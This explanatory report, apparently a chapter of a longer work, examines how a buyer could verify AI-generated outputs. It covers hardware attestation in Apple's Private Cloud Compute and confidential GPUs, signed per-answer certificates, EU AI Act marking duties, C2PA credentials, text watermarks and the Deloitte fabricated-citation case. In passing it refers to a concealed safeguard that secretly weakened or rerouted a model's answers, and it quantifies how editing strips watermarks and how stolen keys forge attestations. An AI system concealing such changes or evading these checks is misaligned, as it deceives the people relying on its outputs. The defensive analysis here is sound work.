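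An audit can take even less computation if the provider opens only a few randomly chosen parts of its computation. One such check may well miss a change, but repeated checks are more likely to catch it. If each audited answer had a 5% chance of exposing a dishonest provider, 50 audits would have a 92% chance of exposing it. That may be enough to deter a company that would lose its customers if caught, but it would not settle a dispute over a single answer.

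*Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) describes how services that already hide the user's text from the host can also verify the result. The researchers adapt secure multi-party computation, in which several servers calculate jointly on data that none of them can read. For one pass through a Llama model with 7 billion weights, their method was about 15 times as fast as the best zero-knowledge proof they compared it with. They acknowledge that its guarantees are weaker, although it withstood many kinds of attack. For a contractor that handles policyholders' personal data and wants privacy anyway, verification would add little overhead.

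A zkSNARK would let the insurer check a single assessment from a closed model without the weights or a trusted auditor. These other methods take less computation, but none offers all of this. Hardware attestation is the closest practical alternative, but the insurer would have to trust the chip's manufacturer.

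## Apple's Private Cloud Compute: attestation by hardware

In hardware attestation, a chip signs a report on the software its machine is running. The host can run a model at close to normal speed because, unlike with FlashProve, nobody has to prove each calculation. Apple has used attestation on a large scale since 2024 in Private Cloud Compute (PCC), the servers that handle Apple Intelligence requests too demanding for an iPhone, iPad or Mac. Apple designed PCC for privacy, so that even its own staff could not read users' requests. The user's device checks a server's software before sending it data, and this also checks what will produce the answer.

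### From the chip to the phone

Attestation begins with a key held in each server's Secure Enclave, a separate processor that stores keys and never releases them. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the company takes high-resolution images of the server's components at the factory, seals the machine and activates a tamper switch. Staff inspect it again at the data centre, where an outside observer monitors the process. Apple certifies the server's keys only after this inspection.

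When the server starts, each piece of software checks the next one before running it. The machine also computes a hash of each piece, called a measurement. Many systems combine the measurements into a single value by hashing repeatedly:

m′ = H(m ‖ c)

Here m is the value so far, c is the hash of the next piece of software, ‖ joins the two, and H is the hash function. If someone swaps one piece, the final value changes, and software that loads later can't restore the expected value. Apple also blocks all code that it hasn't signed and approved for that particular server, and no new code can load once the server is running.

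The server then provides a signed report with its measurements and a public key for encrypting requests. Apple publishes the measurements of every production release in a public, append-only log, so the server's measurements can be matched to a release. Such logs usually rely on a hash tree. The operator hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes pairs of those hashes, until one value remains. Changing an old entry would change that value, and proving that an entry belongs to a log of a million takes only about 20 hashes.

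Before sending a request, the phone checks the report's signature and confirms that the measurements match a release in the log. It then encrypts the request so that only servers that pass both checks can decrypt it.

transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* separates two questions that people tend to merge: whether the operator runs the log honestly, and whether its entries are safe to rely on. The phone doesn't examine the software, so it depends on researchers to do that. Apple publishes each software image within 90 days of listing it, or sooner if a relevant update comes out. A phone may therefore use a release for weeks before any outsider can inspect it.

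### PCC in 2026

In June 2026 Apple extended PCC to Google's data centres. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, the new servers combine Nvidia GPUs, Intel processors and Google's Titan security chip. They run Apple models built with the technology behind Google's Gemini. Apple records the hardware in a public-style ledger that nobody can alter unnoticed, and Apple alone still decides which software its devices will accept. It phased in the protections during a summer preview, so early users of the Google servers did not have all of them.

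Apple also promised to update its PCC security guide. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' documents, shows a revised contents list with new topics such as agents that use tools across several servers. Another entry covers "transitive trust", in which one PCC server checks other servers' reports on behalf of the user's device, so the device relies on that server's software for those checks.

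Users can view a record of their PCC requests on their own devices, but they may not know when to look. *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues, 2026) reverse-engineered Apple's software and found that it chooses between a local model and PCC without telling the user. On the version of macOS the researchers tested, Apple's Mail app used a local model for automatic preview summaries and PCC when the user asked for a summary. Someone who received either summary by email couldn't tell which model wrote it.

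### Confidential GPUs

Dittmar and colleagues note that Apple offered no interface for other companies' software, so the contractor in the insurance example couldn't build its claims service on PCC. It could instead look for a host with similar protections on ordinary commercial hardware.

These hosts use a trusted execution environment, an area that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV isolate a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer running on a real one. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory, so an administrator who copies it cannot read it. Nvidia's H100 extends the protection to the GPU, which does most of a model's calculations, and the system encrypts data travelling between the processor and the GPU. Google has since added this protection to its own AI chips. TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips*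 reported in November 2026 that Google paired the first confidential version with AMD processors.

*OpenPcc* (2026) describes an open-source system of this kind. When a server starts, it creates a key pair and keeps the private key inside the protected area. An Intel service checks evidence from both the Intel processor and the Nvidia GPU, then signs one token covering both. The token includes a hash of the server's public key and a one-time number. The customer's software recomputes this hash before sending anything, which prevents a host from attesting one machine and answering from another. Each token expires after about five minutes.

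The slowdown was small when the researchers ran Llama 3 8B on a single H100. They compared OpenPcc with the same service without hardware protection, using 16 combinations of prompt length and number of simultaneous requests. At the median, the first token took 6.73% longer to arrive and later tokens came 3.78% more slowly. The worst delay to the first token was 28.9%, for a single very short prompt. Fetching a new attestation token took about two seconds, but many requests can share it. If N requests do, attestation adds this much time to each:

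2,032/N + 1.53 milliseconds

That is about 22 milliseconds per request for 100 requests. A model that has to be spread across many GPUs might slow down more than this small one did.

### What the report covers

An attestation report covers only what the system has been set up to measure. Start-up measurements normally include the firmware, the operating system and the serving program. The serving program loads the model weights later, so it has to hash the weight files itself and add the result to the report. It can also hash adapters, the system prompt and the sampling settings. A recipient can rely on these hashes if the report also identifies the serving program and someone has checked that program.

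The contractor could then detect a change to the weights, adapters, prompt or settings without seeing their contents, as it could with the deployment manifest that Camargo proposes. The report wouldn't reveal a limit that the developer had trained into the weights, and neither would a cryptographic proof.

The measurements also have to reflect changes made while the server is running. According to the contents list that ConductAtlas recorded, PCC supports settings that operators can change during operation and files distributed to servers separately. If a host can load an adapter at noon, a report from that morning won't include it, so the software has to either prevent the change or update the measurements. A start-up report also can't cover the policyholder's repair estimate, because the estimate arrives later with the request.

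### Checking an answer afterwards

The contractor's software takes part in the session with the host, so it can check the attestation report and confirm that the answer came from the attested server. The insurer gets the finished text later. A copy of the report would show that some server was running certain software, but the contractor could attach that report to any text.

Even a recording of the encrypted session wouldn't prove that the answer came from the server. In OpenPcc, the customer and the server encrypt their messages with the same session key, so the contractor could have written an answer itself, encrypted it with that key and presented it as the server's.

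To convince the insurer, the server has to sign its answers with a key that the contractor doesn't have. It can create a signing key inside the protected area and include the matching public key in the attestation report. For each answer, it then signs a record:

s = Sign(H(input) ‖ H(output) ‖ time)

The insurer checks the report to find out what software controlled the key, then checks s to confirm that this software handled the input and produced the output.

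*Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) specifies a certificate for individual answers along these lines. It contains the time, the device's identity, the version of the serving software, the numerical precision, and hashes of the query, the response and the list of weight files. An auditor or court would check it in five steps:

1. Confirm that a recognised manufacturer made the security chip.
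2. Check the chip's signature on the report.
3. Compare the start-up measurements with approved values.
4. Compare the hash for the weights with the one the developer published.
5. Hash the response text and compare the result with the certificate.

As with a FlashProve proof, the last step fails if the contractor has edited the text. The certificate has no separate entry for the system prompt, so it would cover that prompt only if the software treated the prompt as part of the query.

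The time needs its own evidence, because whoever runs a server may control its clock. Apple has addressed this problem for photographs with Apple Reference Image, a camera mode announced in September 2026 for the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max (Apple, 2026). The phone fetches a signed timestamp from Apple every 15 minutes on average and puts the most recent one in the photograph's signed data, so the photograph must be newer than that timestamp. After the capture, the phone obtains a second timestamp, which sets the latest possible time.

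An AI host could do the same for text. The insurer would supply a fresh random number, the server would include it in the signed record, and an independent service would then timestamp the record. The answer would have to have been produced after the number and before the timestamp, so the insurer could rule out an assessment written weeks before the claim or backdated after a dispute.

Apple's system also signs what comes out of PCC. The camera sensor signs the raw pixels, and PCC checks that signature and turns the pixels into a viewable picture. Apple's signing service then signs the result, according to the announcement passages quoted in Tsai's *Apple Reference Image* (2026). Someone who receives the picture months later can therefore check it without having taken part in the session. If a fraud comes to light, Apple can revoke one photograph or every photograph from the same sensor.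 The insurer could ask policyholders for such photographs, which would be hard to doctor but wouldn't show how a dent was caused.

Routers present a different problem because they don't control the hosts. *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (Wang and Tian, 2026) describes an attested router that follows customer-approved rules, including which backup hosts it may use and after what kind of failure. Afterwards, it signs a record of the route, the reported usage, the price and the complete response. The prototype completed 30 live requests, none of which used a backup. Such a record can prove which company the router called, but not which weights that company loaded. The signed records of *AEX* can work with existing APIs without special hardware, but the recipient has to trust whoever holds the signing key.

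The insurer's position depends on what the contractor passes on:

| Question | Contractor, during the session | Insurer with the text and a copied report | Insurer with a signed record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was approved software running? | Yes | Yes, on some server at some time | Yes |
| Did it produce this text? | Yes | Unknown | Yes, if the text is unedited |
| When? | Yes, by its own clock | Unknown | Yes, within the timestamps |
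| With which weights and prompt? | Only if the report covers them | Unknown for this text | Only if the report or record covers them |

### Known code, unknown behaviour

A valid report identifies the code, but the recipient still has to find out what the code does. Husain and Nguyen demonstrated this in *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox* (2026) with a small imitation of PCC, in which the client accepted any server whose signed measurement appeared in the log. They listed two photo-resizing programs in the log. For 27 test photographs, both programs passed the same checks and returned identical files, but one secretly kept about 48 kilobytes of data on each photograph.

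That data was a gradient, which training uses to adjust a model's weights. Suppose a neuron computes w·x + b, where x is the picture, w is the neuron's weights and b is a single added number. The gradient for w is x multiplied by some number g, and the gradient for b is g. Dividing the gradient for w by g gives x, so anyone with the gradient can recover the picture. Husain and Nguyen recovered 64 by 64 pixel versions almost perfectly. They used none of Apple's software and stress that they have no evidence of Apple doing anything like this.

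Anthropic could likewise have attested the servers that ran Claude Fable 5 with its concealed safeguard, and every report would have been valid. However, the two programs in the experiment had different measurements, so if an auditor had examined the honest program, a customer could have accepted only its measurement instead of every measurement in the log.

The auditor must be able to connect a measurement to readable code. The best way is a reproducible build, in which anyone can compile the published source and get exactly the same program, with the same measurement. PCC doesn't offer this. Apple publishes the finished programs but only part of the source, and Dittmar and colleagues found that the source doesn't always reflect what the servers do. They overwrote the signature on one of the tokens that authorise a device to use PCC, and the server still answered, although the published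 code checks that signature. Tokens meant for a single use worked two to five times.

Code written in good faith can also contain mistakes. *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) points out that attestation doesn't guarantee the absence of vulnerabilities or backdoors. *Il reçoit 150 000 dollars pour avoir réussi à hacker Apple* (Belfiore, August 2026) reported that Apple had paid a researcher $150,000 for finding a flaw in a check that PCC servers make at start-up. A flaw like this is part of the program, so discovering it doesn't change the program's measurement, and customers then have to stop accepting the old measurement. They also have to decide how strict to be about old hardware and firmware. OpenPcc's own client accepts machines whose security status is "OutOfDate".

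### Trusting the chip maker

Every check so far depends on the chip's keys being safe and the manufacturer certifying only genuine chips. On Apple's own servers, the manufacturer also runs the service. *PCC* (2024), a review by the security company Trail of Bits, warned that attestation gives users only limited guarantees because Apple "effectively owns the attestation keys". OpenPcc's designers make the same objection and instead rely on Intel and Nvidia, which don't operate the service. Auditors give users some outside assurance about Apple's own servers. Apple (2026) published a report on Ernst & Young's examination of Apple's controls over preparing PCC servers, covering the year to April 2026.

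The expansion to Google's data centres partly answers the objection. For components that could leak users' data if compromised, Apple now requires attestation from at least two independent manufacturers, so one dishonest or hacked company shouldn't be able to defeat the check alone. But Husain and Nguyen note that users must also trust more companies' hardware, firmware and supply chains.

Physical access is another weakness. In 2025, academic researchers showed that someone who could open a server could attach inexpensive equipment to its memory and extract secret keys from Intel and AMD systems, in some cases including attestation keys. An attacker with an attestation key can forge a valid report for an unprotected machine. Intel and AMD replied that their products aren't designed to resist this kind of physical attack.

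Apple plans for physical attackers. It inspects and seals its servers, hides users' identities from the system that distributes requests, and has each phone encrypt its request to only a few servers. An attacker who broke into one server could read only a small portion of the traffic and couldn't choose whose requests to read. These measures limit the damage to privacy, but they would do little to protect the insurer from a host passing off a cheap model as an expensive one. The host could sign all its false reports with a single stolen key until the manufacturer revoked it.

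If the contractor's host also owns the servers, the company with the most to gain from a forged report has the physical access needed to forge one. The insurer would be better protected if its contract required the host to rent attested machines in a data centre run by an unrelated company.

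## The EU's marking duty and signed content credentials

Since August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required companies to mark what their generative AI systems produce, whereas hosts can choose whether to offer attestation. The last grace period for marking ended on 2 December, as Jarovsky reported in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026).

### Who has to mark what

Article 50(2) requires providers of systems that generate or alter text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as artificial. A company can be a provider without having trained a model. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), a company that develops an AI system for its own use and puts it into service under its own name is also a provider. The contractor in the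 insurance example, which built a claims service on somebody else's model, probably qualifies as a provider. It may rely on marks that the model's developer adds, but it remains responsible for them.

Deployers have a narrower duty under Article 50(4). They must disclose deep fakes and any AI-generated text they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. Such text is exempt if a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. The contractor sends its assessments privately, so this rule doesn't oblige it to tell the insurer that AI wrote them.

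The insurer probably has no role under Article 50. Under the European Commission's guidelines, for example, a company that commissions an advertisement and leaves the agency to decide how to use AI is not a deployer. The Commission encourages companies that only receive or pass on AI content to preserve the marks on it, but doesn't require them to. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

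Systems that reached the market on or after 2 August 2026 had to comply from that date. An amending law adopted in July gave older systems until 2 December, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI omnibus final green light* (2026). An assessment that an older system generated in October could therefore lawfully lack a mark. Providers that break the rule now risk a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is whichever is lower.

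The marking duty covers summaries and substantial rewriting, but not translations or corrections to spelling and grammar. The European Commission also excludes source code, including comments that form part of it, so an organisation that buys AI-written software can't expect it to be marked. Reasoning traces are also exempt because the guidelines treat them as an intermediate step.

Some business uses are also exempt if the output is strictly technical, only a limited number of professionals at the provider and deployer will see it, and nobody is meant to share it outside. The contractor's assessments don't meet the last condition, because the contractor writes them for the insurer.

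### The code of practice

The Act doesn't prescribe a marking technique, but a voluntary code that a group of independent experts published in June 2026 does. The European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have judged the code adequate. CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories* lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the companies that signed the section for providers. A company that doesn't sign has to show by other means that it complies with the Act.

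The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) requires most content to carry both digitally signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark. Plain text can't carry metadata, so it needs only the watermark, and text under 200 tokens (roughly 150 words) needs neither. Text inside a PDF, a Word document or a web page needs both. Providers may also log their outputs to recognise them later, but a log can't replace the marks.

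Signatories must also supply a free detector. They must test their marks against paraphrasing, repeated translation and deliberate removal, among other things. The code calls for low error rates without setting a figure. By February 2027 signatories must make their watermark detectors work together in some way, so that a recipient doesn't have to guess which company to ask.

Because watermarks in plain text are less reliable, the code allows a company to restrict its detector for them to verified experts such as regulators, journalists and researchers. Ball (2026), in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*, calls this "Machine-Only Transparency", since most people who read marked text can't check it. The objection is strong, because the Commission's own guidelines require providers to make detection available to the people exposed to the content. The code's stated reason is that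 unreliable results could mislead the public, and it allows the restriction only until better detectors exist.

### What a content credential contains

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes the standard for content credentials. IPTC (2026), which sets technical standards for news media, says this standard is the only technology that meets the code's requirements for signed metadata.

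The software that creates a file writes a set of statements about it, for instance that a trained model generated the content. One of these statements contains a hash of the file, excluding the space reserved for the credential. The software then creates a "claim" that lists the hashes of all the statements, and signs the claim with a private key. A certificate attached to the signature names the company that holds the key.

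A recipient's software first checks that the certificate comes from an authority it trusts and hasn't been revoked, then verifies the signature on the claim. Next, it hashes each statement and compares the result with the hash recorded in the claim. Finally, it hashes the file and compares the result with the hash recorded in the credential. This last comparison fails if somebody changed "repair" to "write-off" after signing. The software can't run any of these checks if somebody removed the whole credential.

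Several fields can identify what made the file:

| Field | What it records | Can it name a model? |
|---|---|---|
| Claim generator | Name and version of the software that wrote the credential | Yes, but it often names only the product |
| Software agent | The tool that carried out a particular step, such as creating or editing the file | Yes |
| Digital source type | The kind of origin, such as a trained algorithm | No |
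| Ingredients | Earlier files and other inputs | Yes, if the signer lists the model as an input |

A credential can be valid without naming a model. Bontcheva and colleagues encourage companies to give the name of the AI system, the provider and the time, with the underlying model and its version as a further option. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, the company's credentials indicate that Claude processed the file.

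### How a text watermark works

Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that Claude uses a version of SynthID-Text, a method that Google DeepMind published in 2024. The random numbers used to sample each word come from a secret key and the few words before it. Anyone with the key can later check whether the words in a text fit the key.

Suppose a model has written "The rear bumper is" and gives "scratched" and "scuffed" a probability of 50% each. The software uses the key and the preceding words to assign every possible next word a score of 0 or 1, as if by tossing a coin. It then draws two candidates according to the model's probabilities and keeps the one with the higher score, choosing at random if they tie.

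Half the time, both draws produce the same word, which has a 50% chance of scoring 1. The other half, the draws differ and the winner scores 1 unless both words score 0, so it has a 75% chance. Overall, the chosen word has a 62.5% chance of scoring 1, compared with 50% for a word chosen without the key. If only one word would be correct, such as the name of the car's manufacturer, the software has no choice and the word provides no evidence.

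A detector counts the tokens that score 1. If k of the n tokens do, it calculates how far the count is from chance:

z = (k − n/2) / (√n / 2)

Suppose that 30% of the tokens in a damage assessment involve an even choice like the one above, and the rest involve none. The share that scores 1 is then 53.75%, which nobody could notice by reading. The table shows what happens as the text gets longer, if the detector wrongly flags 1% of unmarked texts:

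| Tokens | Expected number scoring 1 | Average z | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 54 | 0.75 | 6% |
| 200 | 108 | 1.06 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 538 | 2.37 | 52% |
| 4,000 | 2,150 | 4.74 | 99% |

SynthID-Text runs several rounds of this contest for each token, with separate scores, so the same text provides more evidence than in this simplified version. Detection still depends on length in the same way. A detector that could pool four assessments of 1,000 tokens each would do as well as it would with a single assessment of 4,000 tokens.

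In the example, the watermark influences each choice of word, but the scores change with the preceding words, so "scratched" still appears half the time over many contexts. This helps answer critics in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026), who argue that a watermark must make text worse because it influences the choice of words. Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the code, replied that quality suffers only in very short texts. Google DeepMind tested the effect on quality by serving a watermarked model to some Gemini users, and found no significant difference in their ratings. These assurances come from a drafter and a developer, but the mathematics supports them.

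### Editing the text

Because each score depends on the preceding words, changing one word also spoils the evidence from the words that follow it. If the software uses the four preceding tokens, a token counts as evidence only when it and those four are unchanged. If an editor replaces one token in ten at random, 0.9⁵, or 59%, of the evidence survives, and the chance of detecting the 1,000-token assessment drops from 52% to about 18%. Replacing one token in five reduces it to 6%. Real edits tend to cluster in a few sentences and leave longer passages intact, so they do less damage than random ones.

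Few measured figures are available for the marks now in use. Anthropic writes that light editing probably won't remove the watermark completely and that replacing every word will, but its explanation includes no detection rates. In the closest recent measurement, from SUMMARK, a bilingual rewrite cut detection to 79% on average. SUMMARK tested small models trained to prefer certain words, so this result is only a rough guide to Claude or Gemini.

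Someone can try to remove a watermark by asking a model that doesn't add one to rephrase the text. The researcher Raschka points out that this could make the text worse, because a person without the key doesn't know which words carry the evidence and has to change many of them. That may be less of a deterrent for routine text, such as a contractor's writing about bumpers, than for a novel.

### The insurer's two pages

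Suppose the contractor's service uses Claude. It sends the photographs and the estimate to the model, copies the answer into a report template, has an employee correct a few sentences, and emails a PDF to the insurer.

The text probably carries the watermark when it leaves the model. According to its help page, Anthropic supports the watermark on 19 models, on its own services and through cloud partners, and applies it worldwide, so an insurer in the United States would also receive marked text. Six of the older models may not carry the mark reliably if the contractor has changed the temperature or similar settings. The mark may also be weaker in an assessment full of part numbers and prices, because the model has fewer choices of wording than in an essay.

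A content credential is less likely to reach the insurer. Anthropic attaches one when Claude creates a supported file, and the examples it gives are image formats. Here Claude returned only text, and the contractor's own software made the PDF. Even if Claude had produced a signed document, copying its text into the template would not have copied the credential. To follow the code, the contractor itself would have to sign the PDF.

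The insurer can check a credential with any C2PA tool, including a free one from Anthropic, but it may not be able to check the watermark. According to Anthropic, the detector is in private preview for groups such as regulators, journalists, researchers and selected enterprises that need to check their own Claude outputs. An insurer that buys assessments from a contractor doesn't clearly belong to any of these groups, although the contractor might. The code requires signatories to offer detection results as a signed file with a hash of the text and a timestamp. The contractor could forward that file, and the insurer could check the hash against the text it received without trusting the contractor.

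A detected mark would still be ambiguous. Anthropic calls it "not fully conclusive" because people also use Claude to translate and proofread. If a human inspector wrote the assessment in Polish and had Claude translate it, Claude would choose every English word, so the watermark would be as strong as in a text Claude had composed. EU law wouldn't require a mark on that translation. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) notes that work AI only assisted with can look AI-generated.

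A negative result is even weaker evidence. If the insurer thinks there is an even chance that AI wrote the assessment, finding no mark would lower that chance only to about 33%, given the example's detection rate of 52%. The drop would be smaller if the contractor might have used a model without a watermark or deliberately rephrased the text.

Marks may help the insurer more with material that policyholders send in. A policyholder could use an image generator to add a dent to a photograph. A private person has no duty to label the picture, but the generator's provider still has to mark it. A screenshot would remove the metadata but might leave the watermark. An unmarked photograph could still be fake.

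### Prompts, steering and safeguards

Neither kind of mark was designed to record a model's operating conditions. The watermark acts only at the sampling step, so it would work as usual if a host had added a steering vector or switched on an adapter, even though either would change the probabilities. Anthropic could have marked every answer that Claude Fable 5's concealed safeguard weakened, and the marks would have been genuine. Anthropic also says its key can show only whether Claude was likely involved, so a recipient couldn't use it to tell whether Fable 5 wrote an assessment or a safeguard had passed the request to Opus 4.8.

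*Provenance, Not Proof*, a post from the United Nations University, argues that Claude's marks are a narrower step than the news coverage suggested. The limit comes from the rules as much as from the technology. The guidelines state that providers need not keep a full history of a piece of content, and the code's optional logs cover outputs, with no general commitment to keep prompts.

A content credential could carry much more. The C2PA standard already has data types for a generator's prompt and random seed, and companies can define their own statements. A credential for the insurer's assessment could list the model version, the precision, any adapter or steering vector, and whether a safeguard had intervened. The contractor would rather not publish its system prompt, and under the code, companies should keep business secrets out of the metadata. The contractor could instead include a hash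 of the prompt combined with a random value, so that a competitor couldn't test guesses.

The harder problem is who would vouch for each entry, since a company can sign a false statement. No single company in the chain knows everything, so several would have to sign:

| Entry | Who could sign it | What could back it up |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | Developer or host | A published commitment to the weights |
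| Precision, adapters, steering vectors | Host | A chip-signed report on the server |
| Safeguards that intervened | Whoever runs them | Serving logs open to an auditor |
| System prompt | Deployer, and the developer for its own layer | A hash agreed in the contract |
| Photographs and estimates | Deployer | Hashes that the policyholder also holds |
| Later edits | Deployer | A new credential that lists the original output as an ingredient |

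The entry on safeguards would have mattered most in June 2026, and it is also the one where recipients rely most on the developer's honesty. Article 50 does not require such entries, and a company that adds them gives its customers grounds for complaint, so few companies are likely to add them unless customers insist.

### What Article 13 requires

The AI Act requires fuller information about high-risk systems, which include some used in hiring, credit and education. Under Article 13, their providers must give deployers instructions for use that cover the system's purpose, its accuracy and known limitations, the circumstances in which it may cause harm, and how people can oversee it. The instructions must also help deployers interpret the output, explain how to collect the system's logs, and describe any changes the provider had planned when it first assessed the system's conformity with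 the Act.

These rules don't apply yet. According to Uuk, they take effect in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system. Even then, the contractor's service probably wouldn't be covered, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance but doesn't mention claims for damaged cars.

The information Article 13 requires is also about the system in general. A deployer would learn how accurate the system is supposed to be and under what conditions the provider tested it, but not which adapter was active or what the system prompt contained on 14 March. A developer that concealed a safeguard might have to mention its effect on performance, but wouldn't have to report each time it was triggered.

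Article 13 also covers only information for deployers. If the contractor's service were high-risk, the insurer would have no claim to the instructions under that article unless it was itself a deployer. Another provision requires deployers of many high-risk systems to tell people when AI makes or supports decisions about them. A policyholder might therefore be told that AI was involved even if the insurer that paid for the assessment was not.

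The insurer might itself become a deployer if it told the contractor which system to use, for which claims and in what way. The European Commission treats an organisation as a deployer if it takes responsibility for the decision to use a system and for how people use it, even without technical control. The insurer would then take on a deployer's duties as well, so if it only wants the information, it would do better to require disclosure in the contract.

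## Deloitte's report to the Australian government: disclosure by contract and record

A contract can require a supplier to disclose how it used AI, but the buyer still depends on the supplier to comply. In 2025 an Australian government department approved one use of AI in a report it was buying. Two months after delivery, the department learned that the consultants had also used AI for something else.

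### Invented books and an invented quotation

In December 2024 the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consultancy Deloitte to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, the rules and software it applies to people who must meet obligations to receive welfare payments. The contract was worth about A$440,000, according to CFO Dive. Deloitte delivered its final report on 4 July 2025, and the department published it that month.

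Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at Sydney University, told journalists that the 237-page report was "full of fabricated references" (Fortune (2025)). On 22 August a journalist sent the department examples, including two books attributed to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, who confirmed that neither exists, and a law journal article that apparently didn't exist either. Deloitte had also cited a real article by Terry Carney under the wrong title and used it to support advice on software design, although the article is about conditions on welfare payments.

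Five days later the journalist wrote again about a quotation from a judge in a case over a welfare debt. Deloitte had attributed it to paragraphs 25 and 26 of a court order that has no such paragraphs.

Deloitte explained the errors on 2 September in a letter to the Department of Finance. The employment department had agreed to the use of one AI system, a ChatGPT-based tool on the department's own cloud account, to analyse the framework's code. Before issuing the report, Deloitte's staff had also used ChatGPT and MyAssist, the firm's in-house AI platform, to shorten a summary of the court case and to turn the source list and draft references into complete citations in a particular style. A language model asked to complete a reference generates a likely title, whether or not a book with that title exists. Crawford had written blog posts with titles similar to those of the invented books.

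The department demanded that Deloitte return the final instalment of A$97,587.11, about 22% of the original price, and later confirmed a refund of over A$97,000. It posted a corrected report on Friday 3 October, which Region pointed out was just before a long weekend. Deloitte had added a disclosure that a language model helped to analyse the code, a use the department had approved. However, Deloitte's letter listing the changes does not mention any disclosure of the tools that had completed the citations and caused the errors. Deloitte maintained that its findings and recommendations were unaffected.

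### What the department could have learned, and when

On 1 July, three days before delivery, an official sent Deloitte a list of "formatting issues" that included broken links in 11 footnotes, according to emails released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations. Three links led to missing pages, and the others had a stray space in the address. Genuine reports often contain broken links, so these were not evidence of AI use. But if the draft already cited the invented books, the official could have caught them by searching for their titles.

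The department learned the cause much later. Deloitte told the finance department that it had advised its client of "the nature and cause of the errors". The client disputed this on 8 September, saying that Deloitte had apologised for poorly transcribed citations but had never attributed them to AI. It also said Deloitte had acknowledged breaking its own policy on telling clients about AI.

Deloitte's accounts of its quality checks are also hard to reconcile. On 2 September the firm wrote that staff had reviewed the AI output in line with their training and company policy, but had missed some errors. On 14 October its chief executive wrote in an apology that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed" (Deloitte (2025)). A dated list of who had checked which footnote would have shown which account was correct.

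Canadian HR Reporter's *AI vendors and consultants* notes that clients have little way of knowing whether individual consultants quietly use language models. Senior managers at the consultancy may not know either, and the article quotes an expert who doubts that Deloitte as a whole knew.

### The record that was missing

ISACA, an association for IT auditors, argues that a saved prompt and answer are only a transcript. An audit trail should also show who made the request, what data the system retrieved, which controls applied, and which model and configuration were active. The department would also have needed to know what Deloitte's staff changed and checked afterwards:

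| Item | Could Deloitte supply it? | Could the department verify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | Partly. It named GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o as the models behind MyAssist, but did not say which one handled the citations | No, it would have to trust Deloitte |
| Prompts and inputs | Yes, if it kept them. Its letter only describes them | Partly. It could rerun them and look for similar errors, but could not tell whether any were missing |
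| Sources retrieved | It could supply the source list, and any web searches the tools had logged | Yes, for the sources themselves. It could look up each one |
| Settings | Yes for MyAssist, if logged, but only partly for ChatGPT, which OpenAI runs | No |
| Human edits | Yes, if it saved the AI output and later drafts | Partly. It could compare the versions, but would have to trust that the saved output was genuine |
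| Checks | Only if staff recorded them at the time | Partly. It could repeat a sample, but could not confirm who did the original checks |

The department was in a better position with the code-analysis tool, because the tool ran on the department's account and the department could have kept the logs itself. A buyer could require contractors to do all their AI work on the buyer's account, which would give it first-hand records of the approved work. A contractor's employee could still paste a footnote into another chatbot.

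### What Australian buyers now require

In March 2025, while Deloitte was working on the review, the Australian government published model contract clauses on AI. According to the Australian Government Solicitor's *Legal update no. 327*, the clauses for consultants require them to get the buyer's approval to use AI, check the accuracy of its output and keep detailed records. Buyers choose which clauses to include and adapt them to the contract. Deloitte's contract predated the clauses, but the parties could have added them when they amended it on 10 June 2025. Using MyAssist without approval would then have been a breach of contract.

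According to the law firm Mallesons, a weakness of the duty to hand over records is that it lasts only while the supplier is using AI to deliver the service. The department received its first press enquiry seven weeks after Deloitte had finished, so under that wording it might have had no right to the records when it needed them.

The government tightened its rules after the case. According to the Oberon Review, a government plan for AI in the public service would add contract clauses making consultants fully responsible for their work, whether or not they use AI. The Department of Finance also changed the forms for the consultancy panel through which Deloitte had been hired. Buyers must now either allow or forbid AI. If they allow it, suppliers must describe which systems they will use, for what and to what extent. During the work, suppliers may use only approved systems, and must check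 the output and keep detailed records.

These requirements were still in force in July 2026, according to the Department of Finance's *Management Advisory Services Panel for the Whole of Australia Government User Guide* (2026). The guide warns buyers that forbidding AI could make projects slower and more expensive. It also recommends paying in stages, which gives a buyer some leverage over a supplier whose work falls short.

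A form completed before the work started would not have prevented the errors in Deloitte's report, because Deloitte had already given the department a proposal describing the AI tools, their risks and its precautions, and the department had assessed it. Staff used other tools at the end to format the footnotes, which probably looked like clerical work. The duty to use only approved systems would cover that step, but only if those staff knew about it.

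Disclosure doesn't guarantee accuracy either. In October 2026 the state of Western Australia, which has its own procurement rules, sought a refund for a A$166,000 Deloitte study on merging three universities. *WA seeks Deloitte refund over flawed AI-aided report* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Deloitte had disclosed using generative AI to help gather research, summarise information and proofread. The study still cited sources that don't exist. It also gave A$399 million as the total of two costs that add up to A$659 million, though nobody has shown that AI caused that mistake.

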